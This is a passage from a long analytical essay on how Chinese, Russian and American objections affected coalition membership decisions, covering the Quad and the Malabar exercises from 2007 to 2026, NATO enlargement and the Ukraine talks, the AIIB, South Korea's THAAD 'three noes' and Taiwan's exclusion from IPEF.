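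Australia responded on 9 July, when its defence minister, Brendan Nelson, assured Chinese officers in Beijing that closer security ties with Japan were not an attempt to contain China, according to Reuters' *Australia seeks to soothe China military friction* (2007). He then flew to New Delhi, where he said he had told the Chinese that Australia was not seeking a four-way dialogue on "core security and defence issues". *India, Australia to take part in 5-nation naval exercise later this year* (Ramachandran 2011), a news report from the visit that its author later reposted, includes this remark as well as the news that Australia would join the exercise. Howard's government therefore agreed to the exercise in the same week that it refused the talks.

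The exercise took place in the Bay of Bengal in September, with 26 warships, including three aircraft carriers. India's naval planners had a practical reason for inviting so many navies, since one large exercise near home would save them separate ones with Australia and Japan in the Pacific. Beijing denounced the exercise as the first step towards an "Asian NATO", although nobody had planned it as a demonstration of the Quad (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

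Support for the talks then fell quickly. Abe resigned that month, and his successor, Yasuo Fukuda, wanted better relations with China. Howard lost the Australian election in November. On 10 January 2008, three days before his first visit to China as India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh told reporters that the four-nation dialogue "never got going" (Rediff, *India not part of 'contain China' effort*, 2008). On 1 February Australia's new foreign minister, Stephen Smith, said in Tokyo that his government did not propose to add India to its three-way talks with Japan and the United States. Four days later, beside Yang in Canberra, he confirmed that Australia would attend no more four-way security meetings.

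### Three decisions

A Chinese objection might explain three decisions: a US request to go slow on the Quad, Australia's refusal to continue the talks, and India's failure to invite Australia back to Malabar. The four questions about timing, knowledge, conduct and rival explanations have different answers for each decision.

| Question | US caution, late 2006 | Australia's refusal of the talks, 2007–08 | India's non-invitation, 2008–19 |
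|---|---|---|---|
| Did the objection come first? | The démarches did not | Yes, by a few weeks | Yes, but India held the five-navy exercise after it |
| Did the deciders know of it? | They probably knew that China was unhappy | Yes | Yes |
| Did they act or speak as if it mattered? | Yes, in one diplomat's recollection and a later cable | Yes, in the defence minister's own words | Yes towards Beijing, less clearly about Australia |
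| Does a rival explanation fit as well? | Yes | Not in July 2007, largely yes by February 2008 | Yes in 2008, only in part by 2017 |

### Washington asks to go slow

If Shyam Saran remembers correctly, the first sign of hesitation came from the United States. Saran headed India's foreign service until 2006 and then served as Singh's personal envoy. He told the Lowy Institute in 2020 that, shortly before Singh visited Japan in December 2006, Washington wanted Tokyo to put the Quad on hold. Singh chose not to raise this with Abe, and Indian officials advised the Americans to speak to Japan themselves.

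The Bush administration wanted China's help with North Korea and Iran at the time. China was hosting the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and as a permanent member of the UN Security Council it could block action against Iran. Offending Beijing over a forum that did not yet exist would have risked that help for little gain.

The 2007 démarches can't have caused a request made in 2006. China had already been complaining about containment, but it isn't clear from the accounts how many of these complaints American officials had heard by December. The more likely explanation is that they expected China to be less helpful if the Quad went ahead. That would be a form of influence, which China may have had without doing anything.

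Saran's account has weaknesses because he gave it more than thirteen years later and was describing another government's motives. He also said that Australian officials told him in March 2007 that the American change of mind had surprised them. This supports his account, but it too rests on his word.

A US cable that Rudd quotes is better evidence, though it is later. According to the cable, by the time Rudd took office the State Department opposed any four-way meeting at ministerial or sub-ministerial level, to "avoid any impression of an effort to contain China". Rudd also recalls that neither President Bush nor anyone in his cabinet mentioned the Quad when Rudd spent a day with them in March 2008, weeks after Australia had pulled out.

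Despite its caution, the United States sent an official to Manila in May 2007, and its navy took part in both of that year's exercises. Vice-President Dick Cheney favoured the Quad, by Rudd's account, while Bush was wary. Washington seems to have wanted the talks to stay small and quiet, which is different from giving Beijing a say over who attended them.

### Who ended the first Quad

Rudd has spent years disputing the claim that he ended the Quad, arguing that Howard's government had already done so. He cites a US cable, later published by WikiLeaks, according to which Australian officials told Washington and Tokyo on 2 July 2007 that they would not accept four-way defence and security arrangements. He also quotes Downer, who said on 9 July that Australia wanted to develop its relationship with India separately and "not collectively". Nelson's remarks in Beijing and New Delhi followed within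 days.

In 2019 The Australian, a national newspaper, wrote that Rudd and Smith had decided to "unilaterally kill the Quad in 2008, to please Beijing". Jared Owens complained to the Australian Press Council on Rudd's behalf. The newspaper replied that Smith would not have needed to address the matter in February 2008 if Australia had already withdrawn, and that its foreign editor had been in touch with Smith at the time. In *1809 Jared Owens on behalf of Kevin Rudd*, the Council upheld the complaint about the word "unilaterally", finding that Smith was continuing Howard's position and that at least Japan and the United States shared it.

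The ruling supports Rudd on who made the decision, but the Council did not decide whether either government had acted to please Beijing. Rudd's evidence strengthens the case for Chinese influence. If Australia turned down the talks in July 2007, it did so within weeks of receiving the démarche, and Nelson, the minister who announced this, said he had reassured the Chinese about it. He also said in New Delhi that Australia did not want to do anything unnecessary that might cause concern in other countries, "particularly in China". This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the minister himself.

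The main rival explanation is that all four governments were losing interest. This fits February 2008 well but July 2007 badly, because Abe was then still in office and pressing for the Quad, and Singh had not yet declared that it never got going. The United States had lost some interest, which may have made it easier for Australia to refuse, but this does not explain why Nelson reassured Beijing in person.

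Australia was likely to heed China's objections because China was buying huge quantities of its minerals. Chellaney (2007), in *Australia-India-Japan-US Quad*, remarked that month that Australia looked "ill at ease" in the new group. He complained that Nelson wanted to confine it to trade, culture and other subjects outside defence, and asked why anyone would set up a strategic initiative to discuss non-strategic issues. *Australia and the Quad 2* (2022) notes that Howard saw the Quad as a chance to strengthen security links with Japan and India, but describes the economic incentive to stay close to China as overwhelming. These accounts describe Australia's dependence on trade with China, but not a Chinese threat to cut it off.

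The evidence on what moved Rudd's government is more mixed. When Smith met the US defence secretary and deputy secretary of state in Canberra on 23 February 2008, he told them the Quad had "no future" and that there was little enthusiasm for it in Tokyo or New Delhi. US Embassy Canberra's record of the meeting, *AUSMIN 2008* (2008), mentions no American objection. Three months later another embassy cable, *Australia seeks to put relations with Japan back on track* (2008), said Smith had quashed the Quad "citing Chinese unhappiness" at his press conference with Yang.

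Both reports may be accurate. A foreign minister standing next to his Chinese counterpart benefits from presenting a decision as a response to China's concerns, while in front of the Americans he benefits from saying that the other partners had already lost interest. Neither statement reliably shows what Smith and Rudd thought in private. The second cable does count against Rudd's version, because the embassy wrote it in confidence and had little stake in the quarrel between Australia's parties, but it is only one line in a comment about how badly the new government had handled Japan.

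Rudd's own explanation is a fear of entrapment. In his 2019 article, he asked whether Australia should have let its relationship with China depend on China's relations with Japan or India, which Australia could not control. Japan and China had not reconciled over the Second World War, and India and China had fought over their border in 1962.

But Rudd was defending himself more than a decade later, and his government's conduct at the time only partly fits that defence. According to the May 2008 cable, Rudd and senior ministers had recently reviewed security cooperation with Japan, including the three-way talks, and decided to expand it. A government worried about Japan's quarrels with China might be expected to reduce that cooperation too. Perhaps Rudd thought the three-way talks carried less risk because everyone understood their purpose, whereas the Quad might turn into a defence pact.

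Rudd also lists occasions on which he defied Beijing. He criticised its record in Tibet in a speech at Peking University, refused to deny visas to Uighur activists, and kept the telecoms company Huawei out of Australia's broadband network. These examples make it hard to believe that he would do whatever China asked, but they are weak evidence about this particular decision. He gave up almost nothing by making it, because the Quad had no meetings scheduled and no other government was pressing for one. Even the press conference with Yang, which did much to create the common story, was part of a dialogue that observers traced to President Hu Jintao's visit to Australia in September 2007, before Rudd came to power (Hsiao 2008, *Turning the Page on Sino-Australian Relations*).

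Of the three decisions, the protest best explains Australia's refusal in July 2007. The protest had less effect on the Quad than the common story implies. By February 2008 Abe had left office, Singh had distanced himself and the Americans did not want meetings, so the talks would probably have lapsed whatever Smith said. Smith did make it easier for the others to let them lapse. The second Lowy article describes Indian officials as secretly relieved that Australia had taken on the awkward job of leaving.

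### Why India stopped inviting Australia

China formally protested to India before the September 2007 Malabar exercise, but India still added Australia and Singapore to a drill it had held in April with only Japan and the United States. The protest was not enough to keep Australia out that year, so something during or after the exercise must also have contributed to Australia's later absence.

The most visible change was in India. Singh's coalition depended on communist parties for its parliamentary majority, and they saw the exercise as a surrender to American designs. They organised two processions, one from Kolkata and one from Chennai, which met at Visakhapatnam, the navy's main base on the east coast. The defence minister, A. K. Antony, already had misgivings about exercising with the United States and its allies. Under pressure, he assured the public that the exercise was a one-off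 drill and not an "Asian NATO", the label Beijing was using. According to the Carnegie commentary, he then reprimanded the head of the navy and ruled out further multilateral exercises.

The commentary puts Antony's decision before Smith's announcement in February 2008. If this order is right, India can't have first excluded Australia to punish it for leaving the Quad. Rudd also blames Indian domestic politics, and he seems to be right about this even though he has an interest in clearing himself.

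China's part in Antony's decision is harder to judge. The Carnegie commentary says the government "began to wobble" as China objected, and Singh was preparing to visit Beijing at the time. Rudd recalls that Singh had already reassured Hu about the Quad in June 2007. But the communists had their own reasons to oppose military cooperation with the United States, and would surely have protested even if China had not objected. For the first year or two, their opposition explains Australia's absence about as well as the Chinese protest does.

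The left's influence on Singh's government does not explain why India kept Australia out of Malabar for the next decade. The communist parties withdrew their support from the government in July 2008 and lost most of their seats the following year. In 2014 Narendra Modi came to power with a majority of his own and did not need the left's support. India made Japan a regular participant in Malabar in 2015, which Antony's preference for bilateral exercises would have prevented, but it still did not invite Australia.

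In 2017 Australia's defence attaché formally asked to send observers, a form of partial participation that would have involved no Australian ships. Abhijit Singh, a former Indian naval officer, attributed the lack of a reply largely to China. He wrote that India had been wary of repeating the experiment since Beijing's strong reaction in 2007, and that China had expressed displeasure every time the idea came up again. Relations between India and China were especially tense that spring because the Dalai Lama had visited Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Singh expected an invitation to Australia to cross "Beijing's tolerance threshold".

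India turned down the request, and the second Lowy article gives a more specific military reason. The Indian navy could not reliably detect and track Chinese submarines near its own coast, so India would be worse off if an Australian presence provoked China into sending more of them. This looks like anticipatory exclusion, though the evidence comes from analysts close to the navy rather than the officials who made the decision.

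Indian commentators offered another explanation: Australia had proved unreliable in 2008 and might do so again. Some contemporary evidence supports this. The US embassy in Canberra noted in May 2008 that Smith's announcement had dampened relations with India, as had Rudd's separate refusal to sell it uranium. But Rudd quotes the US embassy in New Delhi as summing up the Indian attitude with the words "No Quad, no problem". The grudge has also been exaggerated, according to the second Lowy article. It reports that Indian officials worried less about what Australia had done a decade earlier than about its current ties with China, which some thought were deep enough for Beijing to have infiltrated Australian politics.

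These doubts are partly a rival explanation for Australia's exclusion and partly a delayed result of China's protest. If Indian officials distrusted Australia because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that it had given in to China, then the protest was still helping to keep Australia out ten years later. Smith's decision to make his announcement beside Yang seems to have changed little about the Quad itself, but it may have added to this distrust.

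In November 2017, a few months after refusing the observers, India joined Australia, Japan and the United States in reviving the Quad talks, although China objected to those too. So neither distrust of Australia nor fear of China was enough to keep India away from a meeting, and India held back only at sea. Officials can easily end a meeting, but a four-way exercise in waters where Chinese submarines were already operating carried military risks. Australia tried again in 2018 and India again declined. Modi had held a summit with Xi Jinping that April, and Rudd saw the summit as a deliberate effort to keep India's options open between China and the United States.

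### The reversal in 2020

In May 2020 Indian and Chinese troops began a standoff in Ladakh, on their disputed Himalayan border. On 15 June they fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indian soldiers died. In October India announced that Australia would take part in Malabar, and the Australian navy returned the following month.

After the fighting, India had less to lose by inviting Australia. For years it had kept Australia out partly to avoid worse relations with China, but relations were now the worst in decades anyway. The threat of further Chinese displeasure carried much less weight when India already had tens of thousands of soldiers facing China's army. Inviting Australia also became a useful way to show Beijing that the clash had consequences. The second Lowy article, published in 2017, had ended by suggesting that Chinese pressure in the Indian Ocean might one day produce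 the four-way naval cooperation that Beijing opposed. The pressure came on land instead, with much the same result.

Australia's own relations with China had meanwhile deteriorated. In April 2020 its government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley in May and later restricted beef, wine, coal and other exports, but Australia did not withdraw the call. This was fairly strong evidence against the suspicion, held by some Indian officials, that Beijing had too much influence in Canberra.

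The two disputes overlapped too closely to say how much each contributed. India and Australia were also drawing closer before the deaths in Ladakh. On 4 June 2020 their prime ministers signed an agreement on the use of each other's military bases, which Singh had described in 2017 as on hold. The border standoff was already a month old, so it may have contributed to the agreement too. Without the fighting, India might well still have invited Australia within a few years, but an invitation in 2020 seems less likely.

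Thirteen years passed between Australia's two appearances in Malabar, during which China repeated its objection whenever the question came up, rather than making a single lasting protest. India's reasons for heeding the objection changed from the communists' votes in parliament to submarines and the border. China's attitude hardly changed, but India's hopes of gaining something by keeping Beijing calm did, and when they collapsed, Australia's exclusion ended within five months. The Quad talks had resumed sooner, after ten years, without any comparable crisis.

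### Malabar and the Quad since 2020

All four countries have taken part in Malabar every year since, and Beijing's displeasure no longer seems to affect who is invited. In November 2025 they exercised off Guam, with the frigate HMAS Ballarat representing Australia, according to Baird Maritime's *Quad nations conclude maritime drills off Guam* (2025). The 2026 exercise, held from 5 to 12 November in the Pacific south of Tokyo, focused on hunting submarines. A Chinese military commentator quoted in Global Times' *Quad launches Malabar drills off Japan* (2026) said the exercise would raise tensions in the region and suggested that India's priorities differed from those of the other three countries.

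The Quad's leaders have met less regularly. They met in September 2024 and then not for more than two years. Trade relations between two members explain this gap better than Chinese pressure does. India was due to host the next summit, and President Trump declined to travel there without a trade deal between the two countries, as The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) reported in May. The foreign ministers continued to meet during the gap.

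The leaders finally met in Manila on 17 November 2026, on the margins of a summit of Southeast Asian states. Xi had objected to the Quad as an attempt to encircle China, according to a Reuters report carried in Interaksyon's *Trump meets key US regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026). Trump was on his way to the APEC summit that Xi was hosting in Shenzhen, where the two were due to discuss a trade truce that would expire in January. By Saran's account, the United States had wanted to slow the Quad down in 2006 because it needed something from China. It needed something from China again in 2026, but this time it held the meeting, two days before Trump was due to meet Xi and Russia's president. Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, thought the timing was deliberate and would send a useful signal.

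Japan hosted Malabar and its prime minister went to Manila even though China had effectively cut off exports of some critical minerals to Japan for nearly a year. This is only a weak test of whether economic pressure can separate a member from the group, because China imposed the restrictions over a wider dispute with Japan, not as a penalty for belonging to the Quad. The leaders' statement expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion, including arbitrary limits on exports, but named no country.

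Chinese academics dismissed the Manila summit as "photo diplomacy" in Global Times' *Quad leaders revive meeting in Manila for 'photo diplomacy'* (2026), and argued that most of the group's earlier promises had not been carried out. The leaders did launch a scheme to fund AI projects across the region, with more than $85 million allocated, according to SunStar's *Quad leaders discuss Indo-Pacific security, AI* (2026). They also planned an exercise for their maritime patrol aircraft, which India's foreign secretary said would take place alongside existing drills in Guam in March 2027. A joint release quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity* calls it the aircraft's first exercise "in a Quad context". In 2007 Australia could refuse the talks and still send ships to the exercise. If the Quad begins to run exercises under its own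 name, a member under pressure from Beijing will find it harder to give up one and keep the other.

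## Compared cases: NATO, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, South Korea and Taiwan

Five cases besides Malabar, from 2008 to 2024, differ in who objected, whom the objector pressed, what it could threaten or offer, and who decided on admission. Russia objected in two of them, China in two and the United States in one.

### NATO at Bucharest, 2008

At their April 2008 summit in Bucharest, NATO's leaders had to decide whether to give Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, the alliance's programme for preparing candidates. A plan sets no date for joining and includes no promise of defence. Albania had been in the programme for nine years when the summit invited it to join NATO. But every country NATO had admitted since the programme began had gone through it, so governments on both sides treated an offer as a commitment.

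Russia had no vote, but a single member's refusal would be enough to block a decision. That February, standing beside Ukraine's president, President Putin had said that Russia might have to aim missiles at Ukraine if it joined NATO and hosted American missile defences. Russia also supplied more than a third of Germany's gas, which gave Germany a reason to value good relations whether or not Russia mentioned the gas.

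President George W. Bush wanted both plans approved, and Canada, Britain and the newer members in eastern Europe agreed with him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NATO divided on Georgia Ukraine*. Germany, France and several smaller members refused. They argued that neither country met NATO's criteria, that much of the Ukrainian public opposed joining, and that Georgia had unresolved conflicts and two breakaway regions. The German broadcaster DW reported that they also thought the plans would needlessly provoke Russia just before its president-elect, Dmitry Medvedev, took office. François Fillon, the French prime minister, said that offering the plans was "not the correct response to the balance of power in Europe".

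In private, the French worried about Article 5 of NATO's treaty, which commits every member to help an ally that comes under attack. According to a US cable from January 2008, described in the Kyiv Post, an aide to the US vice-president replied to the French that this hesitation amounted to granting Russia a sphere of influence, because nobody else threatened Ukraine or Georgia. If he was right, fear of entrapment and deference to Russia would have led France to the same decision, so the cable is little help in distinguishing the two motives.

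Chancellor Angela Merkel had publicly opposed the plans since early March, arguing that only countries without internal conflicts should be on the path to membership. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, also pointed to the influence of Germany's energy trade with Russia and of her Social Democratic coalition partners, who had long-standing ties to the east.

Each domestic reason fits only one candidate. Georgia had internal conflicts, but Ukraine in 2008 did not. Many Ukrainians opposed joining NATO, but about three-quarters of Georgian voters had backed it in a referendum that January. Russia's likely reaction applies to both countries. Russia also contributed to Georgia's internal conflicts by supporting the breakaway regions and keeping troops there, so an outside state can sometimes help create the defect that disqualifies a candidate.

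NATO officials had prepared two declarations for the summit, one offering membership action plans and one not, according to RFE/RL (2008). The Czech foreign minister said in RFE/RL's *NATO* that Germany and the United States agreed early on 3 April to let foreign ministers decide in December. Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, then pushed for a stronger promise. The resulting declaration, printed in Civil.ge's *What NATO Summit Declaration Says on Georgia*, stated that Georgia and Ukraine "will become members of NATO" but gave no date.

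Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day* reported that the leaders also said Moscow should have no influence on membership decisions, but it listed the risk of antagonising Russia among the reasons for refusing. NATO's spokesman said the question was when Ukraine and Georgia would get their membership plans, not whether, according to Trend's *No NATO membership plan for Ukraine, Georgia* (2008). One RFE/RL commentary is probably about right that Russia had no veto but, for the first time, had an observable effect on NATO's decision.

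At the same summit, Greece, a NATO member, objected to Macedonia's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. The leaders agreed to invite Macedonia once the two countries had settled the matter (NATO (2011)). Greece could state its demand openly and wait, and the country joined in 2020 as North Macedonia. Ukraine, by contrast, could have met Russia's objection only by giving up its application.

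Russia and Georgia went to war that August. The war persuaded many European leaders to oppose early membership for either candidate, according to the Wilson Center's *Russian Challenge Widens Transatlantic Divide*. In December the foreign ministers gave both candidates annual cooperation programmes instead of action plans.

Merkel defended her decision in 2024, saying that a new member must make the whole alliance safer and not only itself (RBC-Ukraine's *Merkel explains opposition to Ukraine joining NATO in 2008*). In November 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the refusal a mistake and said that Russia would probably not have invaded if the allies had agreed to admit Ukraine (Euronews' *Merz says it was a 'mistake' not to admit Ukraine into NATO*, 2026). But Bush was asking for an action plan, not admission. If Ukraine had then moved towards membership at Albania's pace, it would still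 have been a candidate when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

### Finland and Sweden, 2022 to 2024

In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO commit in writing to stop enlarging. After invading Ukraine two months later, Russia warned Finland and Sweden of military and political consequences if they joined. Both applied in May 2022. Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland that month and then cut off its gas, officially because of disputes over payment.

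This time Russia directed most of its pressure at the candidates, with little effect. Finns and Swedes had stayed out of NATO for decades partly to avoid provoking Moscow, but being outside NATO had not protected Ukraine from invasion. Finnish public support for membership rose from about a quarter to about three-quarters within months. Russia also had fewer forces to threaten them with, because much of its army was in Ukraine, including units normally based near the Finnish border.

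NATO members also had fewer doubts about Finland and Sweden, which belonged to the European Union, had modern forces that had trained with NATO for years, and had no disputed territory. No member argued that they were unready.

Turkey and Hungary, as existing NATO members, delayed the accession of Finland and Sweden. Turkey wanted action against Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorists, and an end to restrictions on arms sales to Turkey. It signed a memorandum with both candidates in June 2022 and then delayed ratification. Hungary's government complained about Nordic criticism of its democracy. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and within days the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey's president had linked to the vote. Hungary's parliament approved it in February, just after Sweden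 agreed to sell Hungary four fighter aircraft.

Turkey and Hungary both had better relations with Moscow than most allies did, but Turkey seems unlikely to have been acting for Russia. Its demands concerned matters that Russia could not settle, and it approved Finland's membership before Sweden's, although Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and Sweden has none. Hungary's motives are harder to judge because it never said clearly what it wanted.

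### Ukraine's membership in the peace talks

Russia has since made Ukraine's exclusion from NATO one of its terms for ending the war. A 28-point American draft peace plan, leaked in November 2025, would have required Ukraine to write into its constitution that it would not join NATO, and NATO to rule out admitting it.

A year later American negotiators were discussing nearly the opposite. President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters on 13 November 2026 that they had asked whether Ukraine would leave the part of the eastern Donbas region it still holds if it could join NATO (The Kyiv Independent's *US floats NATO membership for Ukraine in exchange for Donbas withdrawal*). Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said on a podcast on 25 November that this was one of two main solutions under discussion, according to the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru (2026). The other would freeze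 the war along the front line. Ukraine would then receive guarantees in a treaty with the United States and possibly some European allies (The Jerusalem Post's *Jared Kushner floats Ukraine NATO membership if Kyiv cedes Donbas to Russia*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

Washington cannot deliver NATO membership without the agreement of 31 other governments. According to the same account, Merz had told aides that Ukraine would not join in his lifetime. On 23 November he called President Macron's wish to reopen the question "logical", but went on to describe guarantees "very close" to membership (Știrile ProTV's *Merz*). Ukraine would therefore be giving up territory for a promise that any member could later block, and the members broke no rule when they left their 2008 promise unfulfilled.

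Russia's position is unclear. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 20 November that even "quasi membership" was unacceptable and that Ukraine must first recognise Russia's demand as irrevocable (The Standard's *Russia pushes back against US idea of NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine*). Two days later a Washington Post columnist, citing one unnamed source, wrote that Putin had privately accepted guarantees like Article 5 as long as NATO put no bases or troops in Ukraine (UA.News' *Putin agreed to security guarantees for Ukraine based on the NATO model* (2026)). Kushner says that both sides' public positions differ greatly from their private ones, and he may be right, but as an envoy he also has an interest in making a deal sound close.

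Russia may have hurt its own case by asking for more, as Germany did over Morocco in 1905. Macron said he wanted to reopen the question of Ukraine's membership because of Russia's "maximalist" position, which included demands that NATO withdraw its forces from its eastern flank and that Finland leave the alliance, according to RMF24's *Niespodziewany apel Macrona*. So far, though, he has called only for a discussion.

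At the start of December 2026 the Americans and Europeans were still drafting proposals, which the Americans hoped to send to Moscow soon (Aktuálně.cz, *Trumpův muž popsal detaily jednání s Putinem. Třem klíčovým věcem se vyhnul*, 2026). The Trump administration wants a deal by early January, before the Democrats take control of Congress, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian site Glavred (2026), though Trump denies having a deadline. Some senators are already sceptical. When Kushner told a closed briefing that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, members of both parties reportedly answered "It is!" (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026). No agreement bars Ukraine from NATO, and no ally has set a date for admitting it.

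### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The United States has also tried to keep allies out of a coalition. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed a development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), to lend for roads, power stations and similar projects. American officials worried that it would weaken the World Bank and lend under lower environmental and anti-corruption standards. They lobbied allies, notably South Korea and Australia, to stay out, and neither was among the 21 countries that signed a founding memorandum in Beijing in October 2014.

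The United States was in a weaker position than China had been over Malabar. China was the convener this time, so the United States could not press the convener and had to persuade each candidate separately. It had no credible threat and no reward to offer. Punishing Australia or Britain for buying shares in a bank would have damaged alliances that mattered far more to Washington than the bank did. Congress had also been blocking a reform that would have given China and other emerging economies more votes in the International Monetary Fund, so American advice to work through existing institutions was not very persuasive.

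On 12 March 2015 Britain announced it would join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Its chancellor, George Osborne, wanted Chinese investment and hoped to make London a centre for trading China's currency. An American official complained to the Financial Times about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea and Australia before the end of the month. In late April, President Obama denied that his government had ever opposed other countries joining. The bank began with 57 founding members.

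Britain's decision, China's deadline and China's partial reassurance about how it would run the bank probably all influenced the other European governments, but the dates are too close together to say how much each mattered. Britain's decision may have shown the others that they could ignore the American objection without being punished. They would have had to decide that month anyway, though, because China had set 31 March as the deadline for becoming a founder, with a say in drafting the rules.

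Japan and the United States did not join. Japan had its own reason to stay out, since it is the leading power in the Asian Development Bank, which the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank would partly rival. Canada also missed the founding deadline, joined in 2018 and froze its ties in 2023 over claims of Communist Party influence in the bank. The clearest effect of American lobbying was therefore to delay South Korea and Australia by about five months, and even that is uncertain, because both governments had their own doubts about the bank's rules.

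Washington could not keep its allies from joining the bank. Taiwan also applied to be a founding member, but China turned it down. Under the bank's charter, an applicant that is not sovereign needs the consent of the member responsible for its international relations, and Beijing considers itself that member. Taiwan would not apply on those terms and has never been admitted.

### South Korea and the "three noes"

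In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, to protect against North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory. It also feared that THAAD was a first step towards a joint missile defence network, and eventually an alliance, between the United States, Japan and South Korea. China was therefore objecting partly to South Korea's place in a coalition that did not yet exist.

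About a quarter of South Korea's exports went to China. Beijing stopped group tours to the country, restricted Korean television and music, and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, which had given up a golf course as the site for the system. Chinese officials said the supermarkets had broken fire regulations. China rarely admitted that it was imposing sanctions, which made it easier to lift them later without appearing to retreat. The measures seriously damaged tourism and retailing, but total South Korean exports to China grew in 2017.

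President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017. On 30 October his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told the National Assembly that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and would not turn cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. People soon called these statements the "three noes". On 31 October Beijing and Seoul announced that they would restore normal relations.

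China did not get the existing battery removed, and what it did get required little of Seoul. South Korean governments of both left and right had declined to join an American missile defence network since the late 1990s, and an alliance with Japan, the former colonial ruler, would have been unpopular. Moon may have been stating policies he would have followed anyway. But it is hard to doubt that China influenced the statement itself, because Kang made it one day before the two governments announced their settlement.

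Seoul said she had described its existing policy, while Chinese officials treated her statement as a commitment. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in 2022, had campaigned on adding more THAAD batteries and did not consider himself bound. That August, China's foreign ministry said South Korea had also promised to restrict the use of the battery it already had. Yoon's office replied that South Korea had made no promise and that the system was a matter of self-defence.

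Yoon's government added no batteries, but it moved much closer to the three-way alliance that the third "no" was meant to prevent. At Camp David in August 2023, the leaders of South Korea, Japan and the United States agreed to consult on shared threats, hold joint exercises every year and share missile warnings in real time. The three countries now do much of what allies do, though they did not promise to defend one another and still do not call the arrangement an alliance. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, wanted better relations with China, but his government still took part in the three-way exercise that September.

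China was also slow to carry out its side of the settlement. It lifted its last restrictions on group tours to South Korea only in August 2023, almost six years later.

### Taiwan and the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework

On 23 May 2022 President Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework in Tokyo with twelve partners. Taiwan had indicated interest in joining (Steptoe's *The Biden Administration Announces the Launch of Negotiations* (2022)), and more than 200 members of the House of Representatives and 52 senators wanted it included. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, confirmed the day before the launch that Taiwan would not participate, and said that the United States was deepening its economic ties with Taiwan "in the first instance on a bilateral basis" (Taipei Times' *Indo-Pacific*).

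Several accounts attribute Taiwan's exclusion from the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) to concern that its inclusion would deter other countries. Asia Society's *ASPI Note* on the launch says that others would have opted out for fear of China's reaction. A second Asia Society note, written after the launch, says only that this was "reportedly" a sticking point for some members. Two Taiwanese analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exclusion from IPEF based on geopolitical factors* (2022) thought that Washington left Taiwan out so the framework would not look like an anti-China coalition and drive other countries away.

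This would be anticipatory exclusion, and the evidence for it is plausible but second-hand. The Diplomat's *Why Was Taiwan Left Out of the US-Led IPEF* (2022) finds a rival explanation sensible, that Washington itself did not want a quarrel over Taiwan to overshadow the framework's goals. But the White House needed a strong reason to keep Taiwan out against the wishes of a Senate majority, and the fear of losing several Southeast Asian partners would have been one.

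The framework was also easy to leave. The participants had agreed only to "collective discussions towards future negotiations", according to White & Case's *United States and 12 Indo-Pacific Countries Begin Discussions on Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* (2022), and the United States was not expected to offer them better access to its market. In the worked example of the three partners, admission was worth 10 to each. By contrast, the whole framework may have been worth 1 or 2 to a country such as Malaysia, so even a small risk of Chinese retaliation could have outweighed it.

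### Parallel agreements as a substitute

On 1 June 2022, nine days after the launch, the United States and Taiwan announced separate trade talks covering many of the framework's topics. A year later they signed a first agreement, on customs procedures, regulation, corruption and small businesses. It cut no tariffs, but neither did the framework, whose members never finished its trade chapter. On the subjects the agreement covered, Taiwan arguably did better outside the framework than it would have inside. China also opposed these talks, but they involved no nervous third government that it could pressure.

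Taiwan missed out on the framework's supply chain agreement, under which members warn one another of shortages and respond together. The members also cannot use the agreement to coordinate with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A parallel agreement therefore works best when a coalition mainly supplies rules that two governments can copy, and less well when the coalition's value lies in the other members' commitments. In May 2022, Britain signed declarations with Sweden and Finland, promising help if either was attacked while its NATO application was pending. The declarations were useful for that period, but they did not carry a guarantee from all thirty NATO members. A treaty guarantee for Ukraine would have the same weakness if few European states signed it. It would also depend heavily on the US president at the time, and American officials have told Zelensky that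 they would not station troops in Ukraine.

How an outside state reacts to a membership depends on what it objects to. Beijing's main objection is that other governments might treat Taiwan as a state. The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so their unofficial representative offices signed the trade agreement, which drew less attention to the question of Taiwan's status. Russia objects to the military substance of membership. An American official has described the aim for Ukraine as getting it "as close to NATO as possible without the brand" (Hindustan Times' *The price of Ukraine's ‘Nato-like’ status is Russia's demand*). If Russia's main concern is Western bases and troops, leaving out the NATO name will not satisfy it, and a guarantee it accepted might do little to protect Ukraine.

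The objecting state can also demand concessions in return for accepting a substitute for membership. Grégoire Roos of the London think tank Chatham House warned that a guarantee for Ukraine could become a "Trojan horse" if the wider deal limited NATO's forces in eastern Europe, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *The Trump administration's proposal for NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). Such a limit would give Russia some say over countries that joined NATO long ago.

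### Which differences fit the results

| Case | Objector, and whom it pressed | What it could threaten or offer | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
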